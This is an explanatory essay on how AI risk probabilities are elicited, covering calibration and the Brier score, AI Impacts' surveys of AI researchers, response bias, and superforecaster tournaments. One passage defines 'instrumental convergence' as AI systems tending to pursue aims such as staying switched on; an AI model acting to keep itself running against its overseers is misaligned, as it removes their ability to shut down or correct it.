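# Separating evidence gathering from probability judgment when eliciting AI risk estimates

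## Two kinds of skill behind a risk estimate, and the proposal to separate them

Estimates of AI risk are probabilities that people assign to events such as human extinction, a mass-casualty attack aided by AI, or a permanent loss of human control over AI systems. None of these events has happened, so the estimates rest on judgment rather than observed frequencies. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) reports that experts commonly give their best guess because they have little empirical evidence. Researchers call the planned collection of such judgments elicitation, and the person who states the probability is the assessor. For AI risk, the assessor is usually a domain expert, someone with specialist knowledge of the question's subject, such as machine learning, biosecurity or cybersecurity.

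People who have heard much the same arguments about AI risk can reach very different estimates. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, brought 89 experts and 80 superforecasters together in a tournament on threats to humanity. Superforecasters are generalists who were among the most accurate forecasters in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions that resolved within about a year. *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, published by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that AI experts put the chance of AI-caused human extinction by 2100 at 3% on average, while superforecasters put it at 0.38%, and that long debate brought them little closer. Both groups thought powerful AI by 2100 was about 90% likely, so disagreement about whether the technology would arrive doesn't explain the gap. In a smaller project, the institute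 recruited 22 people because they disagreed about AI, and the worried side, all domain experts, gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe. That is about fifty times the superforecasters' estimate in the tournament, although existential catastrophe is a wider category than extinction.

The experts may see something that outsiders miss, they may know more but be worse at turning what they know into a probability, or people who already fear AI may be the ones who choose to study it. Nobody can tell from the figures alone which explanation is right. One proposed way around this is to have domain experts supply the evidence and arguments, and have people with a tested record of assigning probabilities make the estimates.

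### Knowing a subject and putting a number on it

A virologist may know which laboratory steps defeat most amateurs and still have no idea whether the probability of an attack this decade is 1% or 0.1%. The distinction between these two kinds of skill comes from weather forecasting. Winkler and Murphy (1968) proposed two standards of "goodness" for meteorologists who state probabilities, one normative and one substantive. As *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) summarises them, normative goodness is the degree to which the stated probabilities obey the axioms of probability and express what the assessor believes, and substantive goodness is the amount of knowledge of the topic they contain.

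Normative goodness in this original sense is a fairly weak standard. A forecaster can meet it by giving chances of rain and no rain that always add up to 100%, and sincerely believing them, yet still be wrong about the weather most of the time. Yates (1982), in *External Correspondence*, says that perfectly consistent forecasts can be worthless as a guide to what happens. Later writers broadened the term. For Bolger and Wright (2016), in *Use of expert knowledge to anticipate the future*, normative expertise is command of a field's agreed methods and measures, including the expression of uncertainty as probabilities, while substantive expertise is knowledge of the domain. Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, prefer the name "calibration expertise" for the ability to turn knowledge into probabilities that match the facts. The proposal to separate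 the two kinds of skill depends on this later, stronger sense.

### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Events to which a calibrated assessor gives a 10% probability happen about one time in ten. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. To show that an assessor can be calibrated without discriminating, Stone and Opel borrow the example of a doctor who gives every unborn child a 50% chance of being a boy. The doctor is perfectly calibrated, since about half of the children are boys, but cannot tell one case from another.

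The usual overall measure is the Brier score. For each question, take the stated probability, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, and square the result; then average over all the questions. Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the score splits into parts:

Brier score = *b*(1 − *b*) + calibration error − discrimination

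Here *b* is the share of all the events that happened. Forecasts are grouped by stated probability. The calibration error is the squared gap between a group's stated probability and the share of its events that happened, averaged over all forecasts. Discrimination is the average squared gap between each group's share and *b*.

The term *b*(1 − *b*) depends on the questions, not the forecaster, so raw scores can mislead when forecasters answer different questions. Yates imagines one diagnostician who scores 0.13 on patients of whom 10% had the disease, and another who scores 0.23 on patients of whom 45% had it. Subtracting *b*(1 − *b*) leaves 0.04 for the first and −0.0175 for the second, so the second was more skilful despite the worse raw score. Comparing experts and generalists fairly therefore requires giving both the same questions.

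Suppose an expert and a generalist each forecast the same 100 events, 50 of which happen. The expert sorts them into 50 likely and 50 unlikely events and gets 70% right, but gives every likely event a 95% probability and every unlikely one 5%. The generalist knows less, sorts only 60% correctly, and gives the likely events 60% and the unlikely ones 40%.

| Forecaster | Probabilities stated | Share that happened | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
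|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident expert | 95% and 5% | 70% and 30% | 0.0625 | 0.04 | 0.2725 |
| Calibrated generalist | 60% and 40% | 60% and 40% | 0 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| Expert's sorting, calibrated numbers | 70% and 30% | 70% and 30% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 |

The expert has four times the generalist's discrimination but scores worse than the generalist, and even worse than someone who answers 50% to everything. The bottom row shows the appeal of separating the two jobs. When the expert does the sorting and someone else chooses the numbers, the result beats both people working alone. But this assumes that whoever replaced 95% with 70% knew the expert is right 70% of the time, and that knowledge comes from a track record.

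Lichtenstein and colleagues found this kind of overconfidence in most of the tasks they reviewed, with weather forecasters the main exception. Ranges that should have missed the true value 2% of the time missed it 20 to 50% of the time. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008) reported in *Overconfidence in interval estimates* that people's 90% ranges typically contain the true value about half the time, and that earlier findings were mixed on whether experts do better than novices.

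Stone and Opel tested whether people learn calibration and discrimination separately. They had 84 undergraduates who knew little art history look at slides of artworks and state the probability that each came from the later of two periods. Between two rounds of 100 slides, some students got a graph of their own calibration and a few minutes of advice, others heard a half-hour lecture on art history, and a control group did an unrelated task. On the hard slides, the graph and advice cut the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy from 19 percentage points to 11 but did not improve discrimination. The lecture raised correct answers from 57% to 71% and improved discrimination, but did not reduce overconfidence. On the easy slides, the lecture raised overconfidence from 4 points to 11.

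That is decent evidence that the abilities respond to different teaching, at least in novices over two hours, but it isn't evidence that knowledge matters less. On the hard slides, the lecture lowered the average Brier score at least as much as the calibration advice did. The students who got the advice improved mostly by answering between 30% and 70% instead of 0% or 100%, a simple habit that suits questions with two roughly balanced answers.

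Calibration also takes some knowledge of the subject. Yates considers a forecaster who gives the same probability every time. This forecaster scores best by stating the true base rate, but finding that rate can take a good deal of knowledge. A banker, for example, will guess the default rate on personal loans much better than a layperson will. For AI catastrophe, there is no record of past cases to consult, and people disagree about which past events, if any, are comparable.

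### Four ways to divide the work

In the most common arrangement, the same experts gather the evidence and judge the probabilities. Surveys of AI researchers work this way. So did a Delphi study, in which participants judge anonymously over several rounds and see the group's answers and reasons between rounds. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which drew on 272 experts, explains that rating the severity of 24 kinds of AI risk takes technical knowledge that generalist forecasters lack. It also acknowledges that the experts' probabilities may be less well calibrated than forecasters' would be, and that those who volunteer for such a study may worry about AI more than their colleagues do. Experts also make simple mistakes with numbers. In the expert panel on AI-assisted ransomware in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), one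 expert apparently overlooked the baseline figure for a risk factor and gave an estimate one third as large. Another gave the same estimate for every level of AI capability on one factor, although greater capability should mean more help to attackers. Two examples are too few to show how often experts make such mistakes, but neither seems to come from ignorance of ransomware.

An organiser can instead train the experts and then let them do both jobs. Bolger and Wright think experts can learn to work with probabilities fairly easily if they give it the time, which they often will not. They add that nobody has yet established how much this training improves experts' judgments of uncertainty. In *Training for calibration* (1980), Lichtenstein and Fischhoff trained people intensively, with repeated sessions of general-knowledge questions and feedback on their calibration. Their calibration improved,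 mostly from the first session. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. A lighter approach is to build the correction into the questioning. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) has experts study the material, estimate, discuss their differences and estimate again, and it asks for each number in four steps to curb overconfidence.

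In a mixed panel, experts and generalists debate one another and everyone gives a probability. The 2022 tournament worked this way, and its organisers rewarded participants for accuracy and for written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. This format means the two groups can share evidence with each other. But the experts' probabilities are still pooled with the generalists', and if the two groups don't converge, the organiser has to decide how much weight to give each.

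In the separated design, experts supply data, arguments and counterarguments but no probabilities. Organisers compile this material into an evidence dossier, and other people read it and assign the probabilities. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar idea from a workshop with 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. The participants listed three candidates for turning evidence into the numbers that a risk model needs: domain experts, expert forecasters and AI systems that simulate experts. They saw forecasters as a possible partial substitute for domain experts, which is a weaker proposal than permanently dividing the work between the two groups.

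The separated design is appealing partly because, according to Jackson and colleagues, few people know both a field such as cybersecurity and the current state of AI. Under this design, a security specialist and an AI evaluator could each write half of a dossier. The workshop's participants recognized the same shortage but held that meaningful estimates need people who have both kinds of knowledge.

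### What the separated design takes for granted

Handing the numbers to someone else improves the estimate only if four premises hold. Later sections test each of them.

Separating the work helps only if the best-informed AI researchers available are not also the best calibrated. If they are, splitting it loses information and gains nothing. Stone and Opel found that teaching students can change one ability without the other, but this does not show that working specialists are poor at judging probabilities or that good generalists are better at it on the same questions.

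Experts must also be able to convey what they know in writing or speech. Bolger and Wright point out that experts often have no access to how they reach their own judgments, perhaps because their skill comes from many remembered cases. Ordinary elicitation avoids this problem because an expert can state a probability without being able to explain it, but a dossier contains only what someone managed to put into words. If mostly worried people write the dossier, their worry can also affect which evidence they include, even though they never state a probability.

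The generalists must be able to weigh the material, which includes telling a strong technical argument from a weak one that sounds equally fluent. One hard case from Jackson and colleagues is the probability that a particular AI capability gives an attacker real help with one specific step of a cyberattack. They leave open whether superforecasters can usefully estimate it.

The proposal assumes that calibration carries over to rare and distant events, which is the premise tournaments are least able to check. Superforecasters proved their skill on questions that resolved within about a year. *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks* notes that AI safety questions mostly lack such concrete near-term answers, so it set out to understand experts' disagreements rather than extract a correct probability. In *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, Rae and Alexander raise a similar doubt about safety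 analysis in general. They argue that using experts, pooling several opinions and following a formal technique all make people more confident in an estimate, but do not necessarily make it more accurate.

Brier scores also barely distinguish between estimates at the low end of the scale. Suppose that some class of disaster occurs in 0.38% of cases. By Yates's formula, a forecaster who always said 3% would have a Brier score only about 0.0007 worse than one who always said 0.38%, so an eightfold disagreement about extinction would make almost no difference to the score. Moving estimates away from the extremes, which helped Stone and Opel's students, would push an estimate for such a rare event in the wrong direction.

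## What surveys show when AI researchers assign the probabilities

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI is the largest regular attempt to collect risk estimates from domain experts. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run it four times since 2016. Respondents supply the evidence and judge the probabilities, two jobs that a separated design would split. They receive no evidence dossier and base their estimates on what they already know and believe.

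### How the survey works

For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts collected the names of researchers who had published in 2022 at six leading AI venues, including the conferences NeurIPS and ICML. It found email addresses for 20,066 of them (92%). It then tried out the survey on two random groups of about 1,000 people, offering payment to only one group. After comparing the response rates, it offered everyone $50. About 1,600 addresses failed. Of the 18,459 people whose addresses worked, 2,778 (15%) answered at least one question.

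Each respondent saw only part of the questionnaire. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, which Grace wrote, most questions went to a random 5 to 50% of respondents. This let the team cover more topics and test the effect of wording. If two random groups get different versions of a question and answer differently, the difference comes from the wording or from chance.

Every respondent received two questions about outcomes on the scale of extinction. For one, respondents assumed that AI would eventually do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median probability for the extremely bad outcome was 5%, and the mean was 9%. The other question had three versions, and each respondent saw one.

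| Version of the question (2023) | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems causes such an outcome | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause such an outcome within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very large numbers. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the middle 90% of answers to the most general version of the question ran from 0% to 70%. The median estimate of the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 20, while the mean is about 1 in 6. The press reported the median. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes the January 2024 headlines as variations on a 5%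 chance that AI could wipe out humanity.

Another 1,580 researchers took the survey in December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The report's full title describes their view as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". Some of the forecasts already look far too slow. Todd (2026) points out in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the median respondent did not expect AI to solve an unsolved maths problem like those of the Millennium Prize until about 2054, but by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. Kauk and others still use the 2023 answers as their benchmark for extinction risk.

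### Signs that the answers are not worked-out probabilities

Extinction caused by losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction caused by AI advances in general, because the first is one case of the second. Yet researchers asked about loss of control gave a median of 10%, while those asked the general question gave 5%. No individual contradicted themselves, since each person saw only one version, but the answers taken together break a basic rule of probability and so fall short of normative goodness in Winkler and Murphy's original sense.

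Perhaps naming a cause makes the outcome easier to picture. But the doubling of the median overstates the effect. The means differ by only about three percentage points, and when many people answer either 5% or 10%, a small shift in opinion can move the median from one to the other.

Adding a limit of 100 years left the median at 5%. Respondents may believe that almost all of the danger falls within the next century. Or they may use "5%" to mean "unlikely, but not so unlikely that I'd ignore it", in which case a deadline would make little difference to their answer. The mean fell from 16.2% to 14.4%, so at least some respondents seem to have taken the deadline into account.

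The numbers are also very round. In the 2023 results, every median that AI Impacts lists for a question answered in percentages is a multiple of five. Between about 280 and 2,700 people answered each of these questions, so most of them were probably choosing round numbers. Rounding matters much more near zero than near 50%, because the step from 5% to 10% doubles the risk. Grace would not be surprised if many of the answers of 0% and 1% stood for tiny fractions of a percent. This hardly affects the median or the mean, but it means we can't use the survey to distinguish a researcher who believes in a 1% risk from one who believes in a 0.001% risk.

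Wording had a much larger effect on the questions about timing. AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every *occupation*. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates ought to be close, and if anything the date for occupations should be earlier. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of machines reaching the milestone for tasks by 2047 and the one for occupations by 2116, 69 years later.

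Even for the same milestone, researchers' answers depend on whether they are asked for a number of years or a probability. Half of the respondents get three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and give a number of years for each. The other half get three periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years, and give a probability for each. Someone with a settled view would give matching answers either way. In the 2016 round, researchers asked when there would be a 50% chance of human-level AI gave a median of 40 years, but those asked for the probability of it existing in 40 years gave a median of only 30%.

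A date such as 2047 also depends on choices analysts make after the survey. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts must fit a continuous curve to each person's three answers and then combine the curves, and that both steps take judgment. The extinction questions need no curve-fitting, so their results are easier to interpret, but nobody can test those answers for consistency across years and probabilities.

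The people who run the survey are aware of these problems. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2024) caution in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting. In the *FAQ*, Grace adds that opinions differ so widely on many questions that individual answers must be fairly inaccurate on average, though the group's combined answer could still be good. This is a fair defence of using the median as a summary, but it doesn't help much with the wording effects, because they shift the whole group's answers and combining more answers doesn't remove a shared error.

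### How much the respondents had thought about it

AI Impacts also asked respondents how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The options ran from "very little" (they couldn't remember thinking about it) to "a great deal" (it had been a particular interest). The median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%, both for the whole group and for those who chose "very little" or "a little", for whom the subject had come up in conversation a few times at most. Respondents who had thought about it a lot gave similar but somewhat higher numbers.

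Grace uses this result to defend the survey. If alarmed researchers had been more likely to respond and had raised the median, removing the respondents with a strong interest in the subject should have lowered it, but the median did not fall.

But the same result makes it harder to treat the 5% as expert judgment. Researchers can know enough machine learning to publish at NeurIPS without ever having looked at the arguments about whether advanced AI could escape human control, and many respondents say they hardly have. The survey also gave them little time to consider those arguments, since it takes about 15 minutes and covers many other topics. When people who have barely considered a question give the same median as people who have read about it for years, the first group may have guessed well. But it seems at least as likely that 5% is just a comfortable number for an unlikely disaster,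 in which case the agreement between the two groups is weak evidence that 5% is right.

Grace does answer a related worry, that people who say 5% really mean something far smaller. It comes from an experiment in which people gave vastly lower extinction probabilities when they saw examples of rare events and answered in the form "1 in X". Grace replies that someone who believed the risk was one in a million, and felt they had to enter a whole number, would enter 0% or 1%, not 5%. This seems right, but it shows only that respondents meant to give a number well above zero, which they could have done without having reasons for it.

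Severin Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts to look more directly at what they know about the arguments. They fell into two groups, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and another that saw it as an agent people may not be able to control. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. The experts least familiar with such concepts were also the least concerned about catastrophe.

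Experts may become more worried once they learn the arguments, but it is equally possible that worried people learn the vocabulary, and a single survey of 111 people can't separate the two. Field's result is also slightly at odds with AI Impacts' finding that prior thought makes hardly any difference to the median. But the two surveys measured different things. Knowing a technical term is a stricter test of engagement than remembering having thought about a topic, and people can be concerned without giving a high probability.

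### Whether worried researchers were more likely to answer

Scientific American complained that the survey may have been biased toward alarm. About 85% of the people AI Impacts contacted never answered, so the results depend heavily on whether they differ from those who did.

Grace gives several reasons to think the bias is small. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. About 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any, but they could see at most three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. The median would still be 5% if the 5% who left early were the least worried and another 5%, also the least worried, had skipped the extinction question. Only 10.3% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the impacts of smarter-than-human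 machines, which limits how many could have been AI safety specialists.

Some groups responded less often than others. Women responded at about 66% of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the people contacted. People who had done their undergraduate degree in Asia responded at 84% of the average rate and gave higher extinction estimates, so their lower response rate probably made the survey's extinction estimate too low. AI Impacts also found that authors with more than 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to take part. Their views were similar to everyone else's, with 59% giving at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 57.8% of all respondents. The share was 48% among people with 20 or more years in their field.

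In *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, 40% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something similarly bad. In a comment on the survey, Paul Christiano supposed that researchers who worry about risk were three times as likely to answer. Under that assumption, about 18% of all the researchers contacted would still give at least a 10% chance of such an outcome.

The median is more sensitive to response bias. Suppose that exactly half of all researchers would give an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 5%. AI Impacts would still have found its 57.8% of respondents doing so if those researchers were only about 1.4 times as likely to answer as the rest. At an overall response rate of 15%, that means about 17% of them answering and 13% of the others. Grace's evidence makes a threefold bias very hard to believe, but I doubt any survey of this kind could rule out a gap of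 four percentage points.

One way to find out would be to pay a smaller random sample much more. A commenter on the same post suggested paying about 4,000 people $100 each, and Grace also mentions higher payments as a way to measure the remaining bias.

Grace makes modest claims for the results. The survey shows that some people who work in AI are worried about existential risk, contrary to what has often been said. Governments also have to act on some guess about the future, and Grace thinks the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge. But Grace calls the numbers rough estimates and thinks the right response is often more dedicated analysis rather than action on the exact figures. The questions also combine extinction with permanent disempowerment, so the 5% is not an estimate of the chance that everyone dies. It is unclear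 which outcomes respondents had in mind, and some wrote in that they were thinking of something other than extinction.

### How the choice of expert changes the number

In February 2026, before a summit on existential security, 59 leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and existential risk estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median estimate was 25%, and their mean was 34%. The median was five times that of the AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts, although the leaders' question had a deadline and the general version of the researchers' question did not.

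These 59 people have presumably spent far more time on the arguments than the average conference author. They also chose their careers, and accepted an invitation to this summit, at least partly because they think the danger is serious. Both facts would lead us to expect a high estimate, and we can't tell from the survey how much each contributes. Excluding such people would remove many of those who know the arguments best, but relying on them would mean that the choice of respondents largely determined the result.

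Selection can have a large effect even among non-experts. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard University event, with a question adapted from the 2023 survey. Before the event, the median answer was between 40% and 60%, about twice that of the safety leaders. Part of the difference from the researchers' 5% may come from changes to the wording, answer ranges and two more years of AI progress. But the audience was not a random sample, since its members had chosen to attend an event about AI and extinction.

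Other surveys of researchers seem to point the opposite way, but a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry most about something far more likely. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that the centre asked over 4,000 researchers what worried them most about AI, and that their answers differed greatly from the narrative about existential threats. It doesn't follow that the public debate is badly miscalibrated, as Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) concludes. In AI Impacts' own 2023 survey, 86% of those who rated a list of scenarios had substantial or extreme concern about the spread of false information.

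Questions about policy can't substitute for probabilities either, because someone could want a slowdown whether they put the risk at 2% or 20%. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. In 2023, about 35% of AI Impacts' respondents said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Opinion may have shifted between the two surveys, but their questions were also different.

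### Which faults a separated design could cure

Three faults run through these surveys: poor probability judgment, thin engagement with the evidence, and the selection of respondents.

The separated design directly targets poor probability judgment. An assessor with a tested record should notice that extinction through loss of control of AI cannot be likelier than extinction from AI by any route, and should be able to say whether they mean 1% or 0.001%. An organiser could achieve some of this without replacing the experts, by showing each researcher all three versions of the extinction question and asking them to resolve any contradictions. That would make the researchers' answers consistent but not necessarily accurate, and generalists are worth bringing in only if they give more accurate answers.

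A simpler remedy for thin engagement is to give people something to read and enough time to read it. AI researchers could study a dossier as well as generalists could. The argument for a small separate panel is mostly about money. AI Impacts offered $50 for about 15 minutes. At that rate, an eight-hour day of reading would cost $1,600 per person, or about $4.4 million for 2,778 researchers and $48,000 for a panel of 30. The panel would cost the same whether its members were AI researchers or generalists, so the saving comes from asking fewer people rather than from separating evidence gathering from probability judgment.

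Separating evidence gathering from probability judgment changes the selection problem. If organisers choose assessors for their accuracy on other subjects, fear of AI no longer affects whose estimates are counted. The experts who write the dossier are still self-selected, but how many of them hold each view matters less than it does in a survey. A survey's median shifts if one side answers more often, whereas a dossier only has to include one good version of each serious argument, whether 5% or 50% of experts believe it.

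A dossier can omit one side's best arguments, or include them only as its opponents describe them. To prevent this, an organiser has to recruit authors who disagree, which requires knowing roughly how high each expert thinks the risk is. So even when evidence gathering is separated from probability judgment, the organiser has a reason to ask experts for their probabilities, as long as they keep the answers out of the dossier and use them only to choose its authors.

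## Choosing who assigns the probabilities: experts and generalists in forecasting contests outside AI

Since the 1980s, psychologists have tested whether generalists judge probabilities better than specialists do, mostly using political events. The results are more mixed than popular accounts suggest.

### Tetlock's political experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost 20 years collecting predictions from people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) reports about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts. The Journal of Accountancy, among others, gives a much larger figure of 82,361. Collins explains in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, a summary of the 2005 book, that experts had to rate three possible outcomes for each event, for example that a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election.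 The larger figure probably counts each rating separately.

The experts typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years in their field, but they barely outscored a baseline that gave each outcome a one-in-three chance. They were also overconfident. Tetlock says in the Knowledge at Wharton interview *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* that events they were 90% sure of happened about 70% of the time.

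The most important finding for the separated design is that experts forecast no better on their own subject than on others. Dan Gardner and Tetlock conclude in an essay for Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011) that more knowledge soon stops improving political forecasts. They put that point at about the level of an attentive reader of a good news magazine, and think doctorates and professorships add almost nothing beyond it.

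But the outsiders in this comparison were experts in other fields. Collins notes that Tetlock also tested Berkeley undergraduates, who did far worse than the experts. The study shows that an economist can forecast an African election about as well as an Africa specialist, but not that anyone can. It also didn't include generalists with proven forecasting skill, because nobody had yet tried to identify them.

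Simple rules forecast better than most people did. A formula that predicted more of the same did slightly better than the average expert, and formal statistical models did better than everyone. Neither helps much in estimating the risk of AI catastrophe, because there is no series of past data to extend.

*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) rejects the stronger claim, common in popular accounts, that the experts did no better than chance. Collins, crediting the economist Bryan Caplan, points out that the comparison with the chimpanzee was also rather harsh. Tetlock asked hard questions and offered only plausible answers, so the experts had no chance to show that they could rule out absurd ones.

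Better experts differed from worse ones in how they thought. Tetlock called those who applied one big idea everywhere "hedgehogs", and those who drew on many sources and doubted grand theories "foxes". When events surprised them, foxes changed their minds by about 59% of the amount that probability theory required, and hedgehogs by 19%.

Foxes were especially prone to overestimating probabilities when given detailed scenarios. Tetlock asked some experts whether Canada would break up, then split the possible futures into detailed scenarios and asked for a probability for each. The probabilities should have added up to 1, but they averaged 1.58 overall and 2.09 among foxes. Even after the foxes had scaled their numbers back down, the exercise left them no more accurate than hedgehogs. An evidence dossier that describes a dozen vivid routes to disaster could likewise inflate the estimates of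 otherwise good assessors and make them less accurate.

The average of the hedgehogs' forecasts was more accurate than 95% of individual hedgehogs and about as accurate as the average of the foxes' forecasts. Averaging helped because the hedgehogs held opposing big ideas, so their worst mistakes partly cancelled out. A panel whose members all share one big idea about AI would gain much less from averaging.

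### When specialists had the edge

Tetlock had also asked a few experts about events up to 25 years ahead, and the last of these forecasts came due in 2022. Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 judged which countries would openly become nuclear powers. The 1997 group also judged which borders would change. Tetlock and colleagues compared specialists in each subject with non-specialists.

| Subject | Forecasters | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
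|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear proliferation | Specialists | 0.002 | 0.046 | 0.034 |
| Nuclear proliferation | Others | 0.003 | 0.023 | 0.057 |
| Border changes | Specialists | 0.002 | 0.033 | 0.097 |
| Border changes | Others | 0.002 | 0.038 | 0.092 |

Specialists had twice the discrimination of non-specialists on nuclear weapons, meaning they were better at telling events that would happen from those that would not, but they had no advantage on borders. Calibration was nearly the same for both groups on both topics. If that pattern held for AI, generalists would have no special talent for assigning probabilities, and the specialists' advantage would be in discrimination. A dossier would have to pass that advantage on to the assessors.

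The specialists also overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons less than the others did. This counts against the suspicion that people who study a danger always exaggerate it, though the AI experts gave the higher numbers in the 2022 tournament on threats to humanity.

The evidence is limited. Only 4 of the 13 forecasters in 1988 and 11 of the 34 in 1997 were proliferation specialists, and only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed status. Forecasters also had to answer in steps of 10 percentage points and round small risks down. As a result, 65% of all their answers were zero, and the data can't show whether anyone could tell a 1% risk from a 4% one.

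### The Good Judgment Project

In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, began a forecasting tournament among five research teams. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won the tournament, and its best volunteers became the first superforecasters.

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years of a tournament in which volunteers answered 199 questions that stayed open for about 100 days on average. Every volunteer had at least a bachelor's degree and had completed about two hours of psychological and political tests, and almost two thirds had some postgraduate training, so they were not a cross-section of the public.

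The researchers randomly assigned people to different conditions. Some took a 45-minute course that taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, to average several estimates and to watch for overconfidence. Some worked alone, while others shared information and criticised one another's reasoning in online teams. After the first year, the researchers put the top 2% (60 people) in five teams of 12.

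The table gives average Brier scores for the second year, grouped by how early or late people made their forecasts while a question was open. Mellers and colleagues used a version of the score that is twice the usual one for yes-or-no questions, so someone who always says 50% scores 0.5 instead of 0.25.

| Condition | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
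| Alone, training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecaster teams | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

For people working alone, just 45 minutes of training cut error by about 8 or 9%, and the benefit lasted all year. Working in a team cut untrained people's error by 17% in the first week and 38% in the last, presumably because members had had time to share news by then. In the middle weeks, superforecasters had about a third less error than ordinary trained teams.

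Random assignment makes the figures for training and teams fairly trustworthy. The superforecasters' lead is harder to interpret because it combines the effects of talent, talented teammates and a great deal of work. They made 7.8 predictions per question, compared with 1.6 on ordinary teams. Luck can't explain much of the lead, because lucky forecasters should have fallen back toward the average in the second year, and *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that superforecasters stayed highly accurate two years in a row.

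Superforecasters were better calibrated than the ordinary teams, but a large part of their advantage was in discrimination. This complicates the case for the separated design, because the superforecasters searched for news themselves, shared it, argued over it and kept revising their forecasts. If an organiser gave them a finished dossier and asked for one number, they would lose some of their advantage, but the tournament did not measure how much.

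The questions also differed from those about AI catastrophe. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the tournament's organisers chose questions with reasonable answers between 10% and 90%. One question asked whether a confrontation in the South or East China Sea would kill at least one civilian before the end of 2011. The best forecasters began at about 20%, the usual rate for such events, and sensibly lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. In December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on that question, where 2 is the worst possible score, and untrained people working alone scored 1.31. One such surprise is not evidence of bad judgment, but it takes scores on many questions to tell bad judgment from bad luck, and there are no such scores for forecasts of extinction.

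### The claim that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30%

The project tested volunteers against one another and against other research teams. To compare them with specialists, people usually cite David Ignatius, who wrote in the Washington Post in November 2013 that the top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average for intelligence analysts with access to intercepted messages and other secrets.

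The figure resembles the result of a study by IARPA's Seth Goldstein and colleagues, which covered 139 questions from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler report that the project's best method was 34.7% more accurate than the analysts' prediction market. Both work for Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project. They don't know what Ignatius had seen. When the column appeared, fewer than a fifth of the questions in Goldstein's study had closed.

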